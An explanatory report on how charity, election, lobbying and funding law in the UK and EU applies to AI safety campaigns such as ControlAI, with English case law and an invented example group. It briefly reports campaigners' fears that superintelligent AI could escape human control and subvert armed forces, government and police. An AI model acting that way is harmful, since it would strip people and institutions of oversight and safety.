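# Charity, election and lobbying law for AI safety campaigns in the UK and the European Union

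## Who campaigns on AI safety in Europe, and which laws apply

AI safety is a field of research and policy that tries to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from doing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Most people in the field do technical or academic work, but a smaller number campaign for laws on the most advanced systems. Like environmental or disarmament groups, they meet politicians, talk to the press and ask the public to write to their representatives. In the UK and the European Union (EU), this work falls under charity law, election law, lobbying rules and rules on political money, which developed separately and were not written with AI in mind.

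### What the campaigns ask for

Much of the campaigning concerns superintelligence, which usually means AI far better than people at almost every intellectual task. One of the most visible groups in Westminster is ControlAI, a non-profit that works in Britain and the United States. Its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, defines superintelligence instead by its power, as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". The group holds that such a system could arrive before 2030, that no method exists to control it, and that building it anywhere could cause human extinction.

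Campaigners with such worries make two demands. The milder one is for binding rules on the most powerful systems, in place of voluntary promises by the companies. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, supported by more than 100 members of the two Houses of Parliament, asks the UK's Labour government to deliver the binding regulation that the party promised in its 2024 manifesto. The stronger demand is for a ban.

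ControlAI has also drafted the ban, as the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The bill defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can neutralise, displace, circumvent or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This definition is unusual because it depends on what a system could do to the state and doesn't mention how intelligent the system is. Anyone who intentionally or recklessly worked towards such a system would commit a crime. An individual could go to prison for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The draft would also outlaw some of the work that might lead to such a system, including automating AI research. One of its stated purposes is progress towards an international agreement.

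Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to support it and to use Britain's upcoming G20 presidency to seek a global treaty. The government replied that it did not support the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Backbench bills like this one very rarely become law, as Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out. The bill's value to the campaign probably lies in the speeches, signatures and news coverage it brings.

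Groups that seek modest rules and groups that seek a ban have quite different political aims, but the difference hardly matters for charity law because both want Parliament to change the law.

Other groups besides ControlAI campaign on AI safety in Europe. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, organises protests for an international pause in training the most powerful models. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, worked in Brussels on the EU's AI Act. Some advocates are politicians. Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary who sits in the House of Lords, argued in a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control. Browne is also listed as a supporter of ControlAI's statement, so the people a campaign lobbies can also become its public advocates.

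### What the campaigners do

Which laws apply to a campaign depends more on its activities than on its opinions. ControlAI's *About Us*, for example, lists policy work, draft legislation, press coverage, videos, events, and campaigns online and offline.

Much of the campaigning consists of briefing legislators. ControlAI began by sending unsolicited messages to every member of both Houses of the UK Parliament. *ControlAI 2025 impact report* (Andrea 2026), by the group's founder Andrea Miotti, states that a team of fewer than 15 people had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries by March 2026, and that about half of the British ones went on to support the campaign. By that summer the total had passed 400, across the United States, the UK, Canada and Germany. These are ControlAI's own counts, and the British support rate may not hold for legislators in general, because politicians who agree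 to a meeting about extinction are presumably more open to the idea than those who never answer.

Besides briefing MPs, ControlAI gives them draft legislative text. In addition to the bill, it advised on a 2026 amendment that would let ministers order British data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. More than ten MPs supported the amendment. Between December 2024 and January 2026, over 30,000 people in Britain and the United States used ControlAI's online tools to send their representatives more than 160,000 messages.

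Petitions serve a similar purpose at lower cost. Woolley's *Seek a global ban on superintelligence*, on the UK Parliament's petitions website, called for a worldwide ban and an agreed path for developing safe AI. The government must respond to petitions that reach 10,000 signatures, and a committee of MPs considers those that reach 100,000 for debate.

Campaigners also seek publicity. ControlAI produced 14 videos with online creators who together have more than 20 million subscribers. Other groups buy advertisements or publish research. A research report can be education, lobbying material or both, depending on who receives it and what recommendations it contains.

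### The four questions and who asks them

Four legal questions decide which rules a campaign has to follow. Each has its own regulator or regulators, and the answers differ by territory.

| Question | In the UK | In the EU |
|---|---|---|
| What is the body for? | Charity Commission (England and Wales), OSCR (Scotland), Charity Commission for Northern Ireland | No EU regulator; national authorities |
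| What does its spending around an election look intended to do? | Electoral Commission | Mostly national authorities |
| Whom does it try to influence? | Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists, for paid work on behalf of clients | Secretariat of the Transparency Register |
| Who pays? | Electoral Commission, for election campaigning | Secretariat of the Transparency Register, for declared funding |

A charity may have only charitable purposes, meaning aims that the law recognises as charitable and that benefit the public. Campaigning for a new law can help a charity achieve such an aim but cannot itself be the aim. The Charity Commission's *Political activity and campaigning by charities* defines political activity broadly, to include attempts to influence governments at every level, foreign governments, regulators, and international bodies such as the United Nations. A British charity that urged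 the US government to sign an AI treaty would therefore be engaging in political activity, as would one that lobbied its local MP. Both could do so lawfully if the work supported their purposes and they stayed independent of political parties.

A group that fails this test has not broken the law and can do the same work in another legal form, but without a charity's tax advantages or the public trust that often comes with the name. ControlAI, for instance, operates in Britain as a company limited by guarantee, which has members instead of shareholders.

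England and Wales share one charity law. Scotland has had its own statute since 2005 and its own regulator, the Office of the Scottish Charity Regulator (OSCR). Northern Ireland has a 2008 Act and its own regulator, the Charity Commission for Northern Ireland. The three systems are similar, but each has its own list of charitable purposes and its own register. An English charity that opens an office in Scotland must also register there. For tax, the English definition of a charitable purpose applies throughout the UK.

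The EU has no charity law or charitable status of its own, so a group that wants to work in Brussels has to take its legal form from a member state. Many choose the Belgian international non-profit association. National rules also determine whether the group pays tax and whether its donors get tax relief, so two groups with the same aims can be treated differently in Germany and France.

The Electoral Commission oversees election law across the UK. Its tasks include guiding campaigners who are not standing for election and regulating donations to them, according to the UK government's *Electoral Commission Strategy and Policy*. The Commission calls these groups and individuals "non-party campaigners", while the statute uses the term "third parties". Election law regulates their spending only if it meets the purpose test. As Withers' *Electoral Commission publishes new guidance for non party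 campaigners* explains, an activity meets this test if people can reasonably regard it as intended to influence voters for or against a party, a set of parties that share a policy, or a category of candidates.

"Purpose" means something different here than in charity law. The Charity Commission looks at what an organisation is for, while the Electoral Commission looks at how a reasonable observer would see a particular advertisement or leaflet. A group can meet the Electoral Commission's test without intending to influence votes. Charity law already forbids charities to back parties or candidates, so they seldom meet the test, though Withers note that some did in the run-up to past general elections.

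The election rules apply during the regulated period, which for a UK general election is the 12 months before polling day. OSCR's *When does electoral law apply to charities?* (2025) gives the threshold for registration as £10,000 of regulated spending, including staff costs. Some election law may soon change. The Representation of the People Bill was still before the House of Lords on 26 November 2026, when *Loose ends* (Kambo, 2026) reviewed its remaining gaps. In the EU, national law governs most campaign finance, even for European Parliament elections, although an EU regulation now covers political advertising.

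Lobbying rules depend on whom a campaign tries to influence, and they differ between Britain and the EU. The British register covers consultant lobbyists, but not a campaign group's own employees. Under a 2014 Act, a VAT-registered person or firm must register before communicating personally with a minister or a permanent secretary (the top official in a government department) on behalf of someone else and for payment, according to the Office of the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists' *Advice for parliamentarians and former parliamentarians*. An independent Registrar keeps the list. The Ethics and Integrity Commission's *A trustworthy government must embrace openness* puts consultants' share of all lobbying at only 4 to 6%, and the commission wants a register that covers all lobbying. Scotland has a broader register, for paid lobbyists who speak face to face with members of the Scottish Parliament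 or Scottish ministers.

The EU Transparency Register has a much wider scope. It lists organisations and self-employed people who try to influence EU policy and decisions, whether for clients or for themselves. Charities and campaign groups count as "interest representatives", just as trade associations do. The European Parliament, the Council of the EU (where national ministers sit) and the European Commission run the register through a joint secretariat, which also handles complaints.

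No single regulator oversees who pays for campaigns. The Electoral Commission polices donations towards regulated election campaigning, and the EU register publishes information about funding. Outside those two settings, a British campaign company can generally take foreign money without permission. Questions about funding come up often in AI safety because much of the field's money and many of its organisations are American. American groups commonly take one of two forms, both named after paragraphs of the US tax code. A 501(c)(3) is a tax-exempt charitable body that may lobby only within limits, and its donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. A 501(c)(4) is also tax-exempt and may lobby freely for its aims, but its donors get no deduction. ControlAI's American arm is a 501(c)(4).

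### One campaign, four questions

Backstop, an invented group with an office in London and one employee in Brussels, wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence. Six months before a British general election, it asks every candidate to sign a pledge to vote for a ban, and it spends £60,000 on advertisements that urge people to vote for candidates who have signed. It hires a public affairs firm to put its case to the technology secretary. Its Brussels employee briefs members of the European Parliament. An American 501(c)(4) has given it £300,000.

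Backstop applies to be a charity, stating that its purpose is to secure a ban. The Charity Commission would refuse because that purpose is to change the law. Backstop continues as an ordinary non-profit company.

Backstop has to register with the Electoral Commission as a non-party campaigner because its advertisements ask voters to prefer one category of candidate, appear within the regulated period, and cost well over £10,000. The test is what the advertisements appear to be for, so Backstop has to register even if it cares only about AI and has no view on who should govern.

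In London, the public affairs firm must be on the consultant lobbyists' register before it speaks to the minister. Backstop doesn't have to be, even if its director attends the same meeting and does most of the talking. In Brussels, Backstop itself has to join the EU register, and it will have limited access to the EU institutions until it does.

A registered non-party campaigner may accept more than £500 towards regulated campaigning only from a permissible donor, which broadly means a person on a UK electoral register or an organisation based in the UK. Backstop therefore cannot use the American grant for its advertisements and has to find the £60,000 elsewhere. It can still spend the grant on briefing MPs or on its desk in Brussels, where disclosure rules apply to the money.

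Small changes to Backstop's plan would alter the answers on election and lobbying law, but would bring it no closer to being a charity. If it dropped the pledge and advertised only the dangers of superintelligence, with no mention of candidates or votes, it would probably have no obligations to the Electoral Commission. If it also employed the consultant directly, the meeting with the technology secretary would not have to be registered.

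## How charity law treats political purposes and campaigning

Backstop's application to become a charity would fail on its purpose alone. The Charities Act 2011 sets the test for England and Wales, which Wilde (2024) divides into three parts in *Advocating law reform or government policy change as valid charitable purposes*. An institution must exist for a purpose on the Act's list, such as relieving poverty or advancing education or human rights. That purpose must benefit the public. The institution must also have no other kind of purpose, so a single non-charitable aim disqualifies it.

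The law does not presume public benefit, so an applicant has to prove it with evidence. The purpose has to be beneficial, and the benefit has to reach the public at large or a large enough section of it, as the law firm Birketts explains in *When model charitable objects are not charitable*. Political purposes fail because, in the judges' view, nobody can prove to a court that they are beneficial. This bar rests on decisions that judges made long before the Act, which does not mention politics. That left room to argue that the bar lapsed when Parliament wrote the definition of charity into statute, but the High Court confirmed in *Hanchett-Stamford v Attorney General* (2008) that it had not.

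### From a disputed will to Amnesty International

The bar began with a dispute over a will in *Bowman v Secular Society* (1917). A testator had left the residue of his estate to the Secular Society, a company limited by guarantee whose first stated aim was to promote conduct based on natural knowledge instead of supernatural belief. The challengers argued that the company could not inherit because its hostility to Christianity made its aims illegal. The House of Lords disagreed by a majority and let the company have the money.

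Lord Parker, one of the majority, explained that a company can take a gift outright, as a person can, whatever the donor hoped it would do with the money. That settled the case, but Parker also considered what would have happened if the Society had received the money on trust, and so had to spend it on its stated aims. Several of these, such as disestablishing the Church and changing the marriage laws, were political. Parker reasoned that anyone may campaign for a new law, but a court "has no means of judging whether a proposed change in the law" would benefit the public, and therefore cannot treat a gift for that change as charitable.

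The court therefore did not need the most influential passage in this branch of law to reach its decision. The decision itself is useful to campaigners because it confirms that a non-charitable company may accept gifts for political work.

Parker's further claim that the courts had always refused to treat political aims as charitable is doubtful. *Murky Waters, Muddled Thinking* (Kós, 2020), a speech by the then president of New Zealand's Court of Appeal, lists earlier campaigns that the law had accepted as charitable, including those for penal reform, for temperance laws and against vivisection.

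Parker's aside became binding law in a case about vivisection, meaning experiments on live animals. The National Anti-Vivisection Society claimed exemption from tax on its investment income, which was a little under £2,900 for the year to April 1943. The claim had support from an 1895 decision that societies for abolishing vivisection were charities. The House of Lords overruled that decision in *National Anti-Vivisection Society v IRC* (decided in 1947 but cited by its 1948 report), for two reasons. First, the evidence showed that ending animal experiments would damage medicine and public health far more than it would improve morals. Second, a main object of the society was to change the law. Lord Simonds pointed out that abolition implies compulsion, which only Parliament could supply. Lord Wright added that a tax exemption amounts to a state subsidy.

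These reasons are hard to reconcile. The judges weighed the effects of ending animal experiments and reached a firm answer, but they also endorsed Parker's view that courts cannot tell whether a change in the law would do good.

Lord Porter, dissenting, would have applied the bar on political purposes only to aims that legislation alone could achieve. Slavery and the use of boys to sweep chimneys could in principle have ended by consent, so a law was just the most effective way to end them. Porter objected that, on the majority's approach, anti-slavery campaigners would have stopped being charitable as soon as they asked for a law. His test might have allowed some campaigns against superintelligence to be charitable, because the companies could in principle agree not to build it, but the test never became law.

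The other judges allowed charities some political activity. Wilde quotes Lord Normand, who accepted that a society for preventing cruelty to animals could seek new laws on field sports, as long as this stayed subsidiary to its general purpose.

*McGovern v Attorney General* (1982) gave the rule its modern form. In 1977, Amnesty International's British trustees put £100 into a trust. According to The Philanthropist's *Case Comment* (1983), its purposes included helping prisoners of conscience and their families when they were in need, securing prisoners' release, ending torture, and researching human rights. The Charity Commission refused to register the trust, and the High Court upheld the refusal.

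Nobody seems to have objected to the help for people in need. But securing releases meant putting moral pressure on foreign governments, and Mr Justice Slade held that this and the campaign against torture were political. The research would have been charitable as education on its own, but it was not charitable here because it served the political aims. The trust deed limited all the purposes to those that UK law regards as charitable, but such a clause cannot make a political purpose charitable.

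Slade's list of political purposes is still the standard one: furthering a party's interests, changing the law, and reversing the policy or decisions of public authorities, in Britain or abroad. Wilde collects Slade's reasons for not treating these purposes as charitable. Courts would often find it hard to assess a proposed change. If they endorsed one, they would be doing Parliament's job or the government's, and endorsing a change abroad might cause diplomatic trouble. They would also risk their reputation for impartiality, and the Attorney General, who enforces charitable trusts, would have to act for controversial causes.

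Only the difficulty of assessment depends on what judges can know. The other reasons would hold even if every judge could tell a good law from a bad one, because they concern what judges ought to do. Critics have often disputed the difficulty of assessment. The legal scholar L. A. Sheridan, quoted in The Philanthropist, thought judges were better placed than almost anyone to assess a change in the law.

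Slade also said that a trust with a political purpose fails, but that trustees may use political means to further a non-political purpose. Today's guidance is based on this distinction.

### Education, research and existing rights

Campaigners cannot avoid the bar on political purposes by calling their purpose education. The trustees of Prodem, a demilitarisation project that began in 1994, described its object as educating the public about militarism and disarmament. In June 2000 the Court of Appeal refused it charitable status because the trustees meant to teach their own view of the subject, according to the Law Gazette's *Southwood and Another v Attorney-General*. The judges accepted that peace is generally better than war, but they could not decide whether disarmament was the best way to secure it, because they thought that trying to do so would usurp the role of government. An AI safety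 group faces the same difficulty if it goes from saying that an AI catastrophe would be bad, which hardly anyone disputes, to teaching the public that halting AI development is the way to prevent one.

A one-sided purpose can fail to qualify as charitable even when it has nothing to do with party politics. In *Re Shaw* (1957), which Wilde discusses, the High Court rejected a trust in George Bernard Shaw's will to promote a new English alphabet. The will provided for research, but only to demonstrate the alphabet's advantages, and the judge could not see how "mere advertisement and propaganda" benefited anyone.

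Wilde argues that a charity could exist to research the law and propose new laws if it began from a politically neutral position. Bereaved parents might, for instance, fund an institute to compare countries' drug laws, publish the results and press for whatever changes it came to favour. The court would only have to decide whether expert study of the law is useful, because the institute would have no proposals to judge when it was founded. A body set up to lobby for a ready-made proposal would still not qualify as a charity.

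This argument goes against the usual textbook account. It rests mainly on a Court of Appeal decision that publishing law reports is charitable because it helps the law to develop. Wilde thinks proposing reforms is only slightly different, but the difference seems larger than that, because a publisher of law reports takes no view on what the law should be. A neutral institute for AI law would have a reasonable but uncertain case for charitable status.

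Charity law distinguishes enforcing existing rights from seeking new ones. The Human Dignity Trust supports court cases against laws, mostly abroad, that make consensual gay sex a crime. The Commission refused to register it in 2013, partly on the ground that it sought to change the law of foreign states. The trust appealed, and the First-tier Tribunal (Charity) ordered the Commission to register it in *Human Dignity Trust v Charity Commission* (2014).

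WTLR's *The Human Dignity Trust v The Charity Commission For England and Wales* (2015) summarises the panel's reasoning. The panel reasoned that a country's constitution ranks above its ordinary statutes, so asking a court to test a statute against the constitution means asking it to apply the higher law, which is neither a political purpose nor a political activity. It also found that litigation was only a means of protecting human rights, not an aim in itself, and that the trust did not need to show a benefit to people in England and Wales.

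In April 2024 the tribunal rejected Fundamental Freedom Limited's claim to charitable status, although its objects matched both the Human Dignity Trust's and the Commission's model for human rights charities. The evidence indicated that the founders wanted access to American money for lawsuits against Britain's Covid lockdowns, and the tribunal called the body "a political organ". Birketts find parts of the judgment hard to follow and stress that it is not binding in later cases. Even so, an applicant would be unwise to assume that approved wording will protect it if its plans show a political aim.

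### Can a court judge a change in the law?

Courts in Australia and New Zealand have abandoned the English rule, on different grounds. The Australian group Aid/Watch researched foreign aid, published its findings and campaigned for government agencies to deliver aid differently. The tax authorities withdrew its charitable status in 2006. A lower court agreed, reasoning that the group's ultimate concern was poverty but its main activity was influencing government, so its main purpose was political. The High Court of Australia restored the group's status by five judges to two in *Aid/Watch Incorporated v Commissioner of Taxation* (2010).

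As Kós explains it, the majority reasoned that the Australian constitution depends on communication between voters, legislators and officials, so lawful public debate about how best to relieve poverty benefits the public, whoever is right. The judges therefore did not have to decide whether Aid/Watch's proposals were good. They left open whether debate would also qualify if its subject were further from the traditional heads of charity, which include poverty and education. Justice Kiefel, who dissented, also rejected an automatic bar on political purposes, but she thought that merely asserting views did not benefit the public and wanted proof that the group's views did.

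New Zealand's Supreme Court took a position close to Kiefel's in *Re Greenpeace of New Zealand* (2014). The majority held that a political purpose may be charitable, depending on the end a group seeks, the means by which it would reach it and how it campaigns. They expected most advocacy for causes to fail this test and doubted that Greenpeace would pass. The national registration board refused Greenpeace again, but on appeal the High Court found that Greenpeace's role as a voice for the environment against competing interests was itself a public benefit. The court did not require Greenpeace to show that its views were right.

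These decisions weaken the claim that judges are unable to deal with political causes, because judges in two similar legal systems now do so. They are weaker evidence against the other reasons for the English rule. Under the Australian approach, groups that campaigned for and against the same law might both be charities and receive tax relief. The New Zealand approach requires a regulator to assess a campaign's methods as well as its aims, and Kós thinks the criteria are so vague that they encourage repeated appeals. A judge who wanted to stay out of politics could reasonably prefer a blanket rule to either approach.

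Kós also argues that the old rule favours organisations that want to keep things as they are. The English version covers groups that exist to oppose a change in the law as well as those that seek one, but a group that is happy with the present law seldom has to mention it. Where Parliament has not yet legislated, as with much of advanced AI, the rule mostly burdens people who want new laws.

British campaigners cannot rely on either foreign decision. The House of Lords settled the English rule in 1947, and only Parliament or the UK Supreme Court could undo it.

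### What the Commission allows

The Charity Commission's *Campaigning and political activity guidance for charities*, known as CC9, turns these cases into rules for trustees, the people who control a charity. The current version dates from November 2022 and uses "must" for legal duties and "should" for good practice.

The Commission distinguishes campaigning from political activity, although everyday speech treats most campaigning as political. Campaigning means raising awareness, changing public attitudes or pressing for people to obey existing law. Political activity means trying to secure or oppose a change in the law, or in the policy or decisions of a public body. A single project may involve both.

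| What a charity does | How the Commission classes it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches the public about a danger | Campaigning | No cap, if it furthers the charity's purposes |
| Calls on a government to enforce an existing law | Campaigning | No cap, if it furthers the charity's purposes |
| Presses a private company to change its conduct | Not political activity | Must further the purposes and justify the cost |
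| Supports a bill, or resists the repeal of an Act | Political activity | Never the continuing and sole activity |
| Asks the EU, the UN or a foreign government to change its policy | Political activity | Never the continuing and sole activity |
| Backs a party or a candidate | Party politics | Forbidden |

The rules on campaigning aimed at companies matter in AI because a few firms make many of the decisions that worry safety groups. A charity could ask a developer to delay a model or publish its safety tests, or raise the matter as a shareholder, without engaging in political activity. Asking a minister to compel the firm to delay the model or publish the tests would be political activity.

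The Commission uses the example of a new runway to illustrate the difference between political activity and a political purpose. An organisation that exists to oppose the runway cannot register as a charity, because its purpose is to oppose the government's airports policy. One that exists to protect the environment can register and campaign against the runway, even using the same methods, provided that this is only part of its work.

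A purpose that sounds charitable does not qualify if it can be achieved only by changing the law. The Commission would not accept as a charity an organisation that aimed to protect life by preventing all abortions, since that would require new legislation. It explains the anti-vivisection case the same way. A group that wants to end all animal experiments in the UK cannot be a charity, but a general animal welfare charity may campaign to amend the law on experiments if the amendments would probably serve its purposes. Likewise, a body that exists mainly to oppose the death penalty for adultery in certain countries could not be a charity, but a human rights charity with wider work could run the same campaign.

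In the abortion and animal examples, the Commission asks whether anything short of legislation could achieve the aim, a test close to the one Lord Porter proposed in dissent. This gives applicants limited reassurance, because under the majority's reasoning in 1947, a group does not qualify as a charity if changing the law is one of its main objects, even if it could achieve its aim in other ways.

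#### How much politics is too much

A charity's political activity must not become its "continuing and sole activity". The Commission sets no percentage limit. A charity may devote all its resources to political activity for a period if the trustees have considered the alternatives and concluded that this is the most effective course. In the Commission's example, a long-established charity for preserving a village uses all its resources to oppose a large development. The trustees do not know how long the campaign will last, but they review the decision regularly. A campaign with no realistic end date is riskier because it may start to look like the charity's purpose.

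A new organisation that intends to work "primarily through political activity" cannot become a charity, although an existing one, such as the village charity, may work that way for "a period". This has some logic, because an established charity's record shows its purpose, while a new group has only its plans. But the Commission does not define how long the period may be, or how much other work a new group must do. An AI safety group that spent its first two years lobbying for a bill and applied in the third would probably struggle to register, even if it promised to do research later.

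#### Parties, evidence and trustees' decisions

A charity may support a policy that a party also supports, but never the party, because a party's programme covers many matters that have nothing to do with the charity. Its chief executive may speak at a party conference and may comment on a draft manifesto, if the charity makes the same offer to all the main parties. The charity may publish MPs' votes on its issue to change the MPs' minds. The chief executive may not, in that role, sign a newspaper letter supporting a candidate. The Charity Commission would also worry about a charity that consistently enlisted politicians from only one party, although it accepts that balance is not always practical.

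Campaign material may be emotive or controversial, but it must be accurate and rest on well-founded evidence. For example, the Commission accepted an animal charity's emotive advertisements for a ban on hunting with dogs. Charities need not do their own research, but if they do, or if they endorse someone else's, they should make sure the methods are robust and objective. CC9 has no special rule for forecasts, which AI safety groups often use. A charity can easily find evidence that some researchers expect human-level AI by a certain year, but not that it will arrive by then.

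The trustees decide whether a charity takes part in political activity, even if staff run the campaign. They need reasonable grounds to expect that the campaign will further the charity's purposes, and they have to weigh its cost and its risks to the charity's reputation. The trustees of an animal sanctuary could not decide to campaign for human rights overseas, even if they thought the cause worthy, because the campaign would not further the sanctuary's purposes. Trustees should also set measurable objectives and review progress. The Charity Commission does not substitute its own opinion for theirs if a reasonable body of trustees could have reached the same decision. It recommends that they keep a written record of their reasoning.

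A campaign may fail through no fault of the trustees, and the public attention it attracts may be enough to justify the money spent. Trustees should still be able to answer the criticism that the change they wanted was too unlikely, which could be difficult for those who backed a worldwide treaty against superintelligence. Trustees must also prevent anyone from using the charity to promote their personal political views, and they should know enough about its donors to spot one with an ulterior motive.

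Charities may join coalitions, including with non-charities. The main danger is that partners will spend a charity's money on things outside its purposes, which the Charity Commission calls leakage. If a coalition takes up causes that do not fit those purposes, the charity may have to distance itself or withdraw for a time.

### Complaints and penalties

People often complain about charities' campaigns simply because they disagree with them, and the Commission generally stays out of such disputes. It takes more interest if a campaign has little to do with the charity's purposes, or if the trustees seem to have adopted a political purpose, deliberately or by mistake. The Commission says it has upheld very few complaints about political activity.

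When the Charity Commission looks into a charity's political activity, it usually ends by giving advice. In one case, a charity that helped young people get established in life paid for a newspaper advertisement for an anti-war demonstration. The Commission treated this as a breach of trust because the demonstration had too little to do with the charity's purpose. The trustees agreed and gave undertakings, and the Commission took no further action. Trustees who deliberately misuse substantial funds for improper political activity may have to repay them. In an extreme case, the Commission might remove a body from the register if it had clearly existed for a political purpose.

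The Charity Commission's chief executive restated this approach in *Charities and campaigning* (2026), a statement of 10 February, ahead of elections to the Welsh Senedd and local councils. The chief executive acknowledged that charities faced growing hostility and promised to stand by their right to campaign. The Commission would not be drawn into complaints that "weaponise the legitimate work of charities", but it would assess every concern it received, so an opponent's complaint can still take up a charity's time. According to the statement, charities may criticise a party's policies, but they must never promote or criticise the party itself or a candidate, or appear to do so, and they should avoid attacks on character.

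### Scotland and Northern Ireland

Scottish law has a narrower bar. According to OSCR's *Charities and campaigning on political issues* (2025), an organisation cannot be a charity if it is a political party or exists to advance one. Charities may campaign for or against legislation if this advances their charitable purposes and their governing document does not forbid it. They must not advance a party, and their trustees must be able to show that they are acting in the charity's interests. OSCR mentions no separate ban on a purpose of changing the law and does not use the English phrase "continuing and sole activity".

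The practical difference between Scottish and English law may be small. A Scottish applicant still needs a purpose on Scotland's statutory list, and OSCR describes political campaigning as a way to achieve such a purpose, not as a purpose in itself. A group that existed only to ban superintelligence could not count on being registered in Scotland. Even if it were registered, it might not get tax relief, which depends on the English definition of charity.

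Northern Ireland's rules are closer to England's. The Charity Commission for Northern Ireland's *Guidance on Charities and Politics* bars charities from having political purposes but allows them to engage in political activity within limits. The regulator says that many charities, perhaps most, regularly engage in political activity or campaigning.

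## Which AI safety groups can be charities, and why ControlAI is not one

When a group applies to register as a charity, the Charity Commission first looks at its objects, the clauses in its governing document that set out its purposes. Two AI safety organisations on the register for England and Wales have objects that mention regulation, so an interest in how governments treat AI does not in itself rule a group out. Whether a group qualifies depends on what it wants the regulation to achieve and whether it has other ways of achieving that.

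### Two AI safety groups that are charities

Safe AI London Ltd, usually known as the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), provides offices and services for people who work on AI safety. It registered as a charity on 14 January 2025, according to the Charity Commission's *SAFE AI LONDON LTD*. The Open Charities page of the same name lists its two charitable objects. The first is to advance education in AI safety, partly through research and partly by "contributing in a broad and diverse way to the public debate". The second is to keep the public safe and well by helping with the "safe development, use, governance, and regulation of AI".

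The Cooperative AI Foundation funds research into how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people. Its Open Charities entry, *COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*, shows that it registered in December 2022 and that in 2024 it had six employees, an income of about £2.4 million and spending of £1.7 million. Its objects follow the same pattern as LISA's. They are to advance education and research, and to protect the public's safety and health by promoting the safe "use, development and regulation of AI systems".

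The wording of the education objects follows the case law closely. Research is charitable only if it is useful and the public can learn the results, so both organisations commit themselves to sharing useful findings. LISA's promise of a broad and diverse contribution addresses the problem that kept Prodem from being charitable. Prodem was a disarmament project whose trustees meant to teach only their own view. The foundation's objects have no such phrase, but it needs one less because it supports a field of research and takes no side in a public dispute.

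The safety objects are less clear-cut. Parliament's list of charitable purposes includes advancing health and saving lives, so protecting the public from a dangerous technology is plausibly a charitable aim. Both clauses state this aim and then, after the word "by", list the means, which include regulation alongside development and use. Neither clause specifies a law or implies that there should be more law. LISA could pursue its object by helping a regulator design better tests, or by training the staff who apply existing rules. The Commission could therefore register LISA without deciding whether any new law would be good.

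If the foundation had instead promised to protect the public by securing a licensing system for advanced AI, only Parliament could have delivered that system. The actual wording comes fairly close to this, since Britain has few binding rules on advanced AI and promoting regulation could mean asking for new ones. The Commission presumably read the reference to regulation together with the rest of the clause, which concerns safe ways of regulating, and with the foundation's work of making research grants.

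Under the Charities Act, a body is conclusively presumed to be a charity while it is on the register. A later applicant that copied its wording would not get that presumption. Fundamental Freedom Limited, a company that wanted to challenge Britain's Covid lockdowns, failed to register even though the Commission had approved the same objects for others.

### Education, protection and a ban

Education is the most obvious purpose for an AI safety charity, which might teach the public about the risks of advanced AI through school materials, exhibitions and courses for journalists. The Commission would want to know what the audience was supposed to conclude. Researchers disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, when systems far more capable than people might arrive, and how to respond. A charity could explain why some leading researchers take the risk of extinction seriously and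 why others do not. It probably wouldn't have to give each view equal space, but it should let people make up their own minds.

In 2009 Nigel Lawson, a former chancellor, launched the Global Warming Policy Foundation as an educational charity that was sceptical of mainstream climate policy. After a complaint, the Charity Commission concluded in 2014 that the foundation's website, which covered climate science as well as policy, was not educational because it promoted one position in a controversial field. An AI charity that published only evidence that AI could cause human extinction would risk the same finding, even if it never mentioned a ban.

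A campaigning group has more freedom if it aims to protect the public by several means, because it can hold a firm view about the danger and act on it. Backstop, the invented group that wanted a worldwide ban, could start again with the purpose of protecting people from serious accidents with advanced AI and from its misuse. It might pay for research on testing, train hospitals and power companies to cope when AI systems fail, advise developers, publish safety information and brief MPs on bills. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents, a charity, works in roughly this way. It campaigned for the law that made drivers wear seat belts, but it also teaches people to avoid accidents whether or not the law changes.

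The Charity Commission suggests that groups describe campaigning in their governing documents if it is a major part of their work, although they need no express power to campaign. For example, a human rights charity's document might mention monitoring abuses, helping victims, research, public education, technical advice to governments and comments on proposed legislation. Backstop could write a similar list, but it would help only if Backstop also did the work other than campaigning.

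Backstop would still have to prove public benefit. This should be easy for training that helps a hospital survive a software failure. It is harder for work against disasters that have never happened, where the evidence consists of experiments, expert opinion and argument. The likely disadvantages to the public matter too. Those of testing AI models are small, so modest evidence of danger may justify it. Stopping AI development might prevent a catastrophe but would also delay medical and other advances. The judges in the anti-vivisection case relied partly on a loss of that kind.

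Securing a ban on superintelligence is not a charitable purpose, and it was rejected as one in Backstop's first application. A group with this purpose would still not qualify if it sought a treaty instead or added education as a second object.

A group could try to avoid Parliament by asking AI companies to agree not to build superintelligence. Pressing a private company is not political activity, so this purpose would not count as political. The group would still have to show that not building it would benefit the public on balance. It would also need an answer if the Charity Commission suspected that the agreement could not hold without government enforcement.

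Campaigners could not set up a charity to win a ban. If Parliament passed one, though, they could set up a new group to make sure companies obeyed it, and that group might well be a charity, because making sure that people follow existing law does not count as a political purpose. A group that monitored compliance with the EU's AI Act might well be a charity for the same reason, provided it could show a public benefit.

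| Purpose | Could it be charitable in England and Wales? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Educating the public about AI risk | Yes | Whether people can reach their own conclusions |
| Protecting the public from AI disasters by several means | Probably | Evidence of benefit, and real work besides lobbying |
| Persuading companies not to build superintelligence | Uncertain | Whether the benefit outweighs what the public would lose |
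| Securing a legal ban on superintelligence | No | The aim is a change in the law |
| Seeing that companies obey an existing ban | Probably | Enforcing existing law is not a political purpose |

### ControlAI's purpose

ControlAI calls itself a non-profit, but that is not a legal status in Britain. The Charity Commission notes that many people wrongly assume some well-known campaigning organisations are charities. ControlAI's British company is registered as Secure Future Research Ltd, according to its *Privacy Policy*. The name suggests a research institute, but charitable status depends on an organisation's purposes.

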